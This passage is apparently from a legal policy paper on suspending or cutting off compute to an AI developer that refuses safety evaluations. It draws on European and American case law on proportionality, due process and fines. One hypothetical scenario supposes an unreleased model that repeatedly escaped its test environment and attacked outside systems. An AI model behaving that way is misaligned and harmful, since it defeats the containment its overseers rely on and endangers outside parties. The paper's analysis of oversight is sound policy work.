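Larkfield might then struggle to get its chips back. FTC staff cite reports from late 2023 of developers waiting months for AI chips from the major cloud companies. If Larkfield's supplier rents its machines to someone else under a long contract, a one-month suspension could leave Larkfield without them for much longer. Switching suppliers also takes time, especially for a developer whose software is built around one cloud company's chips. OpenAI still seemed to be moving its work to Microsoft's cloud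 17 months after it agreed to do so in 2019.

Suppose Larkfield sees a 5% chance each year of a cut-off costing $6 billion, and owning its data centres would halve the loss. That protection would be worth $150 million a year. Microsoft's capital spending, nearly all of it on cloud and AI, reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024. The risk of a cut-off alone would hardly justify spending on that scale, but it could tip the decision for a developer that already wanted its own data centres because chips were scarce or its suppliers were competitors. If enough developers built their own, cutting off compute would gradually become a weaker sanction.

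### What size thresholds do for small developers

Few small developers could respond to a cutoff by building their own infrastructure. FTC staff cite a survey of start-ups in which none used its own hosting infrastructure. A size threshold can exempt small developers from the sanction, depending on what it measures. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds for assessments would exempt them, but the compute threshold in S. 2938 could cover a young company that had trained one very large model and sold little.

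A small developer would find a suspension much harder to survive than a large one would. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to list its shares. That would more than cover the purchase commitments and leases due over the following year. A start-up with six months of cash could run out before a judge heard its appeal. Lawmakers could offer small developers free evaluations and more time to comply without exempting a powerful model just because its maker has few customers.

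A threshold doesn't protect small firms that build products on Wren, but a few small developers might benefit from Larkfield's suspension. One cloud company in the FTC study wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods. Larkfield's 60,000 chips could help such start-ups, unless the cloud company gave the chips to its own lab.

### When a few firms are most of the market

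Heim and colleagues expected their proposals for compute providers to have a limited effect on competition. The rules would cover only providers with very large AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They acknowledged that existing partnerships had raised competition concerns, and that a proper analysis would have to be broader.

Their argument is convincing for routine duties such as keeping records, because large developers can afford the paperwork and most cloud customers would have none to do. It is weaker for a cut-off, because the few firms covered make up much of the market. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* indicates this concentration, although start-up revenue leaves out Google and Meta. In Slash's card data, Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 98% of AI spending.

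If the government suspended all of Anthropic's models and Anthropic's customers in the Slash data moved to other developers in proportion to July spending, OpenAI would receive 93% of the business. The real figure would be lower, since many large contracts aren't paid by card and some customers would choose Google. But a sanction against either Anthropic or OpenAI could still leave the other with enough market power to raise prices.

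The June data are more reassuring, but that ban was short and left Anthropic's older models on sale. Heim and colleagues are probably right about a short suspension of one model. Nobody has tested their expectation against a long suspension of everything a leading developer sells.

### Keeping the sanction neutral

The authority should decide whether Larkfield has refused a safety evaluation and which services must stop. The cloud company should only carry out the order, because it may profit from interpreting the order broadly or, if it owns part of Larkfield, narrowly. If it has either interest, an independent technician should confirm that it has disconnected the right machines and no others.

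A binding duty of equal treatment should cover what happens to the freed chips. Keeping 60,000 chips idle would cost $2.9 million a day, assuming rent of $2 per chip per hour, so reserving them all for Larkfield would be wasteful. The cloud company could rent them out on short contracts and return them to Larkfield when the suspension ended. It should offer those contracts to outside developers on the same terms it gives its own lab. The duty should also bar its sales staff from using confidential information about Larkfield's customers to win their business.

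Recusal can keep people with conflicts of interest away from the decision. Officials who own shares in Larkfield or a competitor should take no part in the case. At the cloud company, employees who develop or sell its models should not carry out the order. A company that reports a flaw should give evidence but have no say in the sanction.

Orders against owners need to have a similar effect, which may require different wording. Larkfield sells Wren mainly through its API, while Google and Microsoft also put AI models into search and office software. An order that closed only the API would hurt Larkfield more, so an order against an owner should also cover its other products that use the model. If the authority stops Larkfield's training, it should also stop the owner's training and send inspectors to check. An owner that kept inspectors out would face an earlier suspension of sales.

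Cloud companies also need legal protection when they obey a cutoff order. Larkfield might sue its supplier for breach of contract, and a supplier that feared a lawsuit might delay. The law should protect a supplier that does what the order requires, even if a court later cancels the order, but not one that disconnects more than the order covers. If the cloud company closed Larkfield's unrelated accounts and Larkfield's customers moved to the cloud company's own lab, Larkfield should be able to claim damages.

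## How severe the sanction may lawfully be

If a cloud company disconnected more of Larkfield than an order covered, a court assessing damages might also ask whether the order itself was too severe. The answer depends on whether the cut-off counts as punishment, which would trigger criminal-law protections, and on whether its aim justifies the harm it does. European courts weigh the harm against the aim directly, while American courts mostly examine the government's procedure and reasons.

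### When a civil order counts as punishment

The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself whether a sanction is civil or criminal, even if the statute calls it civil. Its judgments bind 46 countries, including Britain and every EU member. The court uses three criteria from *Engel v. the Netherlands*, a 1976 case about discipline in the Dutch army. Its *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains the criteria.

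The court first looks at how national law classifies the offence. A criminal classification is decisive, but the court gives little weight to a civil one. It then considers the nature of the offence, including whether the rule binds everyone or only a particular group, whether it aims to punish or deter, and whether the penalty depends on a finding of guilt. Finally, it looks at the maximum penalty the law allows. Either the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty can be enough on its own to make a case criminal.

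The court doesn't always classify sanctions as criminal according to how much they hurt. It treated a 10% tax surcharge as criminal because the rule applied to taxpayers in general and aimed to deter them. It did not treat striking a lawyer off the register as criminal, because the rule applied only to one profession and the loss was not necessarily permanent. Fines from competition authorities have counted as criminal, which suggests that the EU's fine for refusing access to a model might too.

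A short suspension is less likely to count as a criminal penalty. In *Escoubet v. Belgium* (1999), a Belgian prosecutor had withdrawn a driver's licence after an accident, on suspicion of drink-driving. The driver got it back six days later. The European Court of Human Rights held, by 14 votes to 3, that the withdrawal was a precaution and not a criminal penalty. It required no finding of guilt and could normally last no more than 15 days.

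Larkfield's suspension would be harder to present as a precaution, because its main purpose is to make the company open Wren to testers. Still, the duty binds only a few developers, and Larkfield could end the suspension at any time by giving access. A six-month suspension that continued after Larkfield gave access would look much more like punishment.

An authority could also turn a civil measure into a criminal one by offering it as an alternative to prosecution. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), a prosecutor wrote to a business owner to say that his premises would close and that he could pay a settlement to avoid prosecution. The court treated the letter as a criminal charge. An authority that told Larkfield to accept a suspension or face prosecution would risk the same result.

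American courts give the civil label much more weight. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hudson v. United States* (1997). John Hudson controlled two small Oklahoma banks, and a regulator accused him and two colleagues of arranging loans for him in other people's names. They settled in 1989, paying between $12,500 and $16,500 each and agreeing to stay out of banking unless regulators gave written permission. In 1992 prosecutors charged them over the same loans, and the three men argued that the government had already punished them.

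The court disagreed. When Congress intends a sanction to be civil, a judge may treat it as criminal only on the "clearest proof" that it is punitive in form and effect. The court found that a ban from an industry was nothing like imprisonment, and that a civil sanction may aim to deter. It also abandoned an earlier approach that could treat a sanction as punishment solely because it was far out of proportion to the harm. Large losses alone would therefore not make Larkfield's suspension criminal.

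Larkfield would have one argument that Hudson lacked. The court described an industry ban as taking away a "privilege voluntarily granted", but nobody gave Larkfield a licence to sell Wren. This argument probably wouldn't meet such a demanding standard.

| Measure against Larkfield | Likely status in Strasbourg | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension until it gives access | Civil | Civil |
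| Six-month suspension, whatever it does | Could be criminal | Civil |
| Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Criminal | Civil, but may require a jury |
| Prison for an executive who defies an order | Criminal | Criminal |

### What criminal status would change

If the sanction counted as criminal in Europe, Larkfield would be entitled to the presumption of innocence, adequate time to prepare a defence, and the right to question witnesses. An agency could still impose the sanction. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a competition fine from an Italian agency because judges could fully review the decision.

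Larkfield could also invoke the right not to incriminate itself, but this might not protect the model. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the court held that the right does not cover material that exists independently of the accused person's will, such as breath samples. Wren's weights seem to fit that description. Written answers about what Larkfield's staff knew would be harder to compel.

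In the United States, the government would have to prove the refusal beyond reasonable doubt, and it could not punish Larkfield criminally for the same offence twice. It might still be able to prosecute an executive who later defied the order. As Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in *Hudson*, two offences are different if each requires proof of something the other doesn't. The government would have to prove that there was an order to establish wilful defiance, and that there was a request for access to establish the original refusal.

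Civil fines can involve a jury too. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court barred the securities regulator from imposing penalties for fraud through its own in-house proceedings. On 4 June 2026 it allowed the telecoms regulator's penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T Inc* explains that the cases differ because the telecoms regulator can collect only after a new trial in which its own findings carry no weight. An AI authority could copy that arrangement for fines, though collection would be slow. A suspension probably doesn't need a jury, because it resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without one.

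### Proportionality in Europe

Under EU law a measure has to be suitable (able to achieve its aim), necessary (no milder measure would work as well) and balanced (its harm is not out of proportion to the aim). The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in *Fedesa* (1990), when it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. The court gave lawmakers wide discretion, but an order against one company has to be justified on that company's facts.

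An API suspension is suitable for making Larkfield cooperate, because it costs the company $100 million a day. It is poorly suited to stopping thieves from stealing Wren's weights, so the authority should not defend it on that ground.

Necessity is harder to show when the law also provides a large fine. If Larkfield had sold $100 million a day throughout the previous year, a fine of 3% of turnover could reach about $1.1 billion, well above the $610 million it expected to save by refusing. A European court would then want to know why the Commission hadn't tried the fine first. If the previous year's sales were only $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, and the Commission could show that a fine was unlikely to work. The Commission could also argue that a fine would leave Wren on sale, untested, during years of appeals.

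Balance depends largely on Larkfield's customers. A suspension with no exemption for hospitals might fail even if nothing milder would move Larkfield.

The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test when a government takes away a company's right to trade. *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008) concerned the closure of Moldova's largest internet provider. Megadat had moved its headquarters in November 2002 but had not updated the address on its licences. In September 2003 the telecoms regulator gave 91 companies ten days to correct failings or risk suspension. Megadat submitted its new address on time. On Friday 3 October the regulator asked Megadat for more information, and on Monday 6 October it declared the licences invalid without waiting for an answer.

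The regulator gave 59 companies that had ignored the warning altogether only a three-month suspension. Megadat had to close and sell its assets. The state-owned company that disconnected it also offered Megadat's customers its own internet service with no connection charge.

The court ruled unanimously for Megadat. The government showed only theoretical harm from the missing address, and the regulator had always known where to find the company. The regulator had given Megadat no hearing, and the Moldovan courts had checked only whether Megadat broke the rule, without weighing the breach against the penalty. Larkfield's breach is more serious because it prevents the evaluator from doing its job. But an authority that closed Wren's API while Larkfield was still answering questions within the deadline would repeat Moldova's mistake.

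Two later Moldovan cases show how much a company's record and the regulator's warnings matter. In *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the revocation of a television channel's licence after the channel had repeatedly and seriously breached its duty to keep its news politically balanced. In *Gospodăria Țărănească Chiper Terenti Grigore v. the Republic of Moldova* (2020), the Court found a violation where officials had withdrawn a quarry's licence after giving unclear warnings. A vague demand that Larkfield "cooperate fully" would therefore be a weak basis for a suspension.

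### Due process and excessive fines in America

The US Constitution has no general proportionality rule for regulation. It does forbid the government from taking property without due process, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, provides the usual test for what process is due. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake, the likely benefit of extra safeguards, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

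The Supreme Court used this method to uphold Montrym's suspension without a prior hearing. Under the same method, Larkfield would probably get a hearing first, because it has far more to lose and its refusal is harder to establish. If officials had evidence of an imminent attack, the balance would change and they could hold the hearing afterwards.

The Constitution also bans excessive fines. Pacific Legal Foundation's *From Austin to Pung* describes a case in which the government tried to keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was "grossly disproportional" to a reporting offence. A developer that refuses a safety evaluation also fails to give the government information, though the refusal may conceal something much more serious than undeclared cash.

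The ban has also limited fines by states since 2019, as *Our Anemic Excessive Fines Clause* (O'Hear, 2025) recounts. Developers should not expect much protection from it, as the title suggests. The ban probably doesn't apply to a suspension, because it covers payments to the government, and a suspension would cost Larkfield sales without paying the government anything. It could apply to daily fines, or to hospital payments that an authority withheld from Larkfield and then kept. The authority would be safer holding that money in an account and releasing it once Larkfield gave access.

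### The bank that won on procedure

The most useful American protection against the suspension itself is the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. *FBME Bank Ltd. v. Lew* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2015) shows how the Act applies when the government cuts one company off from services that others provide.

FBME was a bank chartered in Tanzania that operated mainly in Cyprus. In July 2014 FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for fighting financial crime, found FBME to be a serious money-laundering concern and linked it to at least 4,500 suspicious transfers worth $875 million. A year later FinCEN issued a rule forbidding American banks to hold accounts for FBME, which would have shut it out of the dollar system. Like an order to Larkfield's cloud company, the rule bound FBME's suppliers, not FBME itself.

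On 27 August 2015, the day before the rule was due to take effect, the court blocked it. The judge thought the evidence probably supported FinCEN's view of the bank, but found two likely breaches of the Act:

- FinCEN had relied on unclassified documents that it never showed FBME, including news articles and a blog post about fake antivirus software. It could keep classified evidence and banks' confidential reports secret, but that made it more important to disclose the rest.
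- The statute let FinCEN either ban the accounts or place conditions on them. FinCEN never explained why conditions wouldn't be enough.

FBME also argued that FinCEN had violated its right to due process. The judge did not decide this, partly because it was unclear whether the bank had enough presence or property in the United States to claim that right. A foreign AI developer with no American office or assets could face the same problem.

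FinCEN reopened the rule for comments in November 2015 and asked specifically about the undisclosed documents and possible alternatives (FinCEN, *FBME Bank Ltd*, 2015). The court blocked the rule a second time before upholding it on 14 April 2017 (Money Laundering News). FBME's victory delayed its exclusion by almost 20 months but did not prevent it.

An AI authority would need to avoid such a delay, and could do so by giving Larkfield the evidence and explaining in writing why each milder measure would fail. American law generally requires that explanation, while EU law requires the authority to choose a milder measure if it would work as well.

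American banks closed FBME's accounts after FinCEN proposed the ban, before any rule took effect. A cloud company might likewise drop Larkfield as soon as it heard of a preliminary finding, so the authority should keep such findings confidential until Larkfield has had a hearing.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have done badly under the standard in *FBME*. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and cited the risk of military-intelligence use without explaining which such uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review points out. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so Anthropic would mainly have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A law on refusing safety evaluations should leave ordinary judicial review in place,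 or officials will have little reason to consider milder sanctions.

### Pressure without an order

An official might try to avoid all these requirements by calling Larkfield's cloud company and suggesting that it drop Larkfield as a customer. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) limits this tactic when the aim is to punish speech.

The Supreme Court has held that officials may try to persuade companies, but may not coerce them into punishing somebody's speech, even if the target has broken the law. The case concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance and banking in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018 and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back its business with the NRA, some of whose insurance programmes had broken the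 law. *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by one of the NRA's lawyers, reproduces much of the court's opinion.

The opinion also explains why officials are tempted to target suppliers. An insurer cares less about the NRA's message than the NRA does, so it gives in to pressure more easily. A cloud company with thousands of customers might drop Larkfield for the same reason.

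The ruling would not protect a developer from pressure unrelated to speech. If an official wanted only the missing test records, Larkfield would have to rely on other laws. Larkfield would have a much stronger claim if the call came a week after its chief executive criticised the testing programme.

A developer with a strong claim may still get no compensation. The Supreme Court ruled only that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*). In July 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from the lawsuit (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025), and in February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. A law penalizing refusals should therefore forbid informal requests to suppliers and require a written order for every cut-off, which the developer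 can challenge.

### A start-up that disputes the security terms

Suppose Pellworth, a start-up of 40 people, has trained one very large model. The evaluator wants a copy of the weights on its own servers. Before the deadline, Pellworth objects that those servers are insecure and offers full testing on Pellworth's servers instead.

No cut-off would be proportionate while this dispute is open. Pellworth has offered another way to answer the evaluator's questions, and the authority can resolve the dispute by ruling on that offer. An order to preserve the model and test records would be enough until the ruling, which the authority should be able to make within two weeks.

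If the ruling allows testing on Pellworth's servers, the matter ends when the tests begin. If it requires Pellworth to hand over the weights and the company still refuses, the authority could stop it from taking new customers for 30 days at a time, which would let it keep its current income. The restriction should end when the evaluator has the access specified in the ruling. If Pellworth still refused after two such periods, a wider suspension might be justified, but a judge should approve it first because it would put the company's survival at risk.

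### Larkfield keeps promising access to Wren

Suppose the developer Larkfield stops arguing and promises full access to its model Wren "next month", three months in a row. After a final warning and a hearing, a ban on new customers would be the easiest restriction to defend, because it limits the spread of an untested model without cutting off existing users.

The authority needs to give more explanation for stopping the training of Wren's successor, because the dispute is about Wren. It could reasonably argue that Larkfield benefits from delay, since the company will replace Wren before anyone has tested it, and that pausing training removes that benefit. It should first consider whether delaying only the successor's release would also remove it.

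Closing Wren to existing customers is the step European courts are most likely to reject. The authority would have to show that a fine and the earlier restrictions had failed or were bound to fail, and it would have to give hospitals more time before they lose access. An American court would probably accept the step if Congress had authorised it and the agency had explained its choice.

Each order should last six weeks. The first would cover the pause in training and the ban on new customers. The authority would have to issue a second order, confirming that Larkfield was still withholding access, before existing customers lost service on day 42, and a third before it cut off hospitals on day 90. All restrictions should end on the day the evaluators confirm that they have working access, and another promise from Larkfield should not be enough to lift them.

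### A dangerous model that nobody has released

Suppose instead that Wren is available for testing but Larkfield refuses all access to Wren's unreleased successor. An employee gives the authority internal records showing that the new model repeatedly broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems.

Here the authority could act before a hearing by banning the model's release, confining it to an isolated system and pausing its training, because there is already evidence of the danger each measure addresses. No customer would lose a service, so the balance of interests favours the authority far more than with Wren. Closing Wren's API would go too far because the evidence concerns a different model. Cutting off all of Larkfield's compute would also be excessive.

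The first order should last no more than 14 days, with a hearing during that time, and later orders six weeks each. Once Larkfield gives access, the authority should lift any restriction that rests only on the refusal. The ban on release could continue until the tests are finished, and after that only if the results justify a preventive order.

Neither the EU nor the United States has a clear power to do all this to a developer for refusing a safety evaluation, but the model's attacks on outside systems might bring it under the EU's rules if they affected the EU market.

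### Can a refusal prove danger?

Larkfield could object to any suspension of Wren on the ground that its refusal proves nothing about the model, and it would be largely right. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and developers of dangerous models refuse evaluation three times as often as others. A refusal then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to examine the model more closely, but three out of four models whose developers refuse would still be harmless.

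The authority should therefore justify the suspension by the developer's breach of duty, not by a catastrophe it can't show is likely. This also limits how severe the suspension can be. The refusal prevents the evaluator from answering particular questions about a model people are using, so the authority should cut off no more than it needs to get those answers. Unlike Moldova, which could not name any practical harm from Megadat's missing address, the evaluator could list the tests it had been unable to run.

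The opposite objection is that requiring proof of danger lets a developer protect itself by withholding the only test that could provide it. This is a strong argument for making refusal a separate ground for suspension, but it does not justify treating every untested model as dangerous. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed despite scientific uncertainty. It also held that regulators can't act on a purely hypothetical risk and must assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow.

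If such an assessment reveals a specific danger in Wren, the authority can act on it at once. Otherwise, the authority can still impose gradually stronger restrictions to obtain access, but it has no basis for an emergency shutdown.

### Six limits on a refusal order

A law that replaced prosecution with a cut-off could meet most of these legal requirements by including the following limits:

1. **A clear duty.** The law should state which developers must accept evaluation and what access they owe. A request for anything beyond that should not lead to a suspension.
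2. **A warning.** The developer should get a written list of what is missing, a date and the planned restriction. If it supplies everything on the list in time, the authority should not suspend it for the earlier delay.
3. **The narrowest effective cut.** The authority should explain why a fine or a smaller restriction wouldn't secure access, and should show the developer all the evidence it can lawfully disclose.
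4. **Automatic expiry.** An order should lapse after six weeks unless the authority shows that the developer is still withholding access. An emergency order made before a hearing should lapse after 14 days.
5. **Prompt review.** An independent judge should be able to examine the facts and suspend the order before existing customers lose service. In an emergency, the judge should hear the case within days of the cut-off.
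6. **Restoration once access is given.** Service should resume within a day of the evaluators confirming that they can work, whatever they later find. A bad result would need a separate preventive order with its own evidence.
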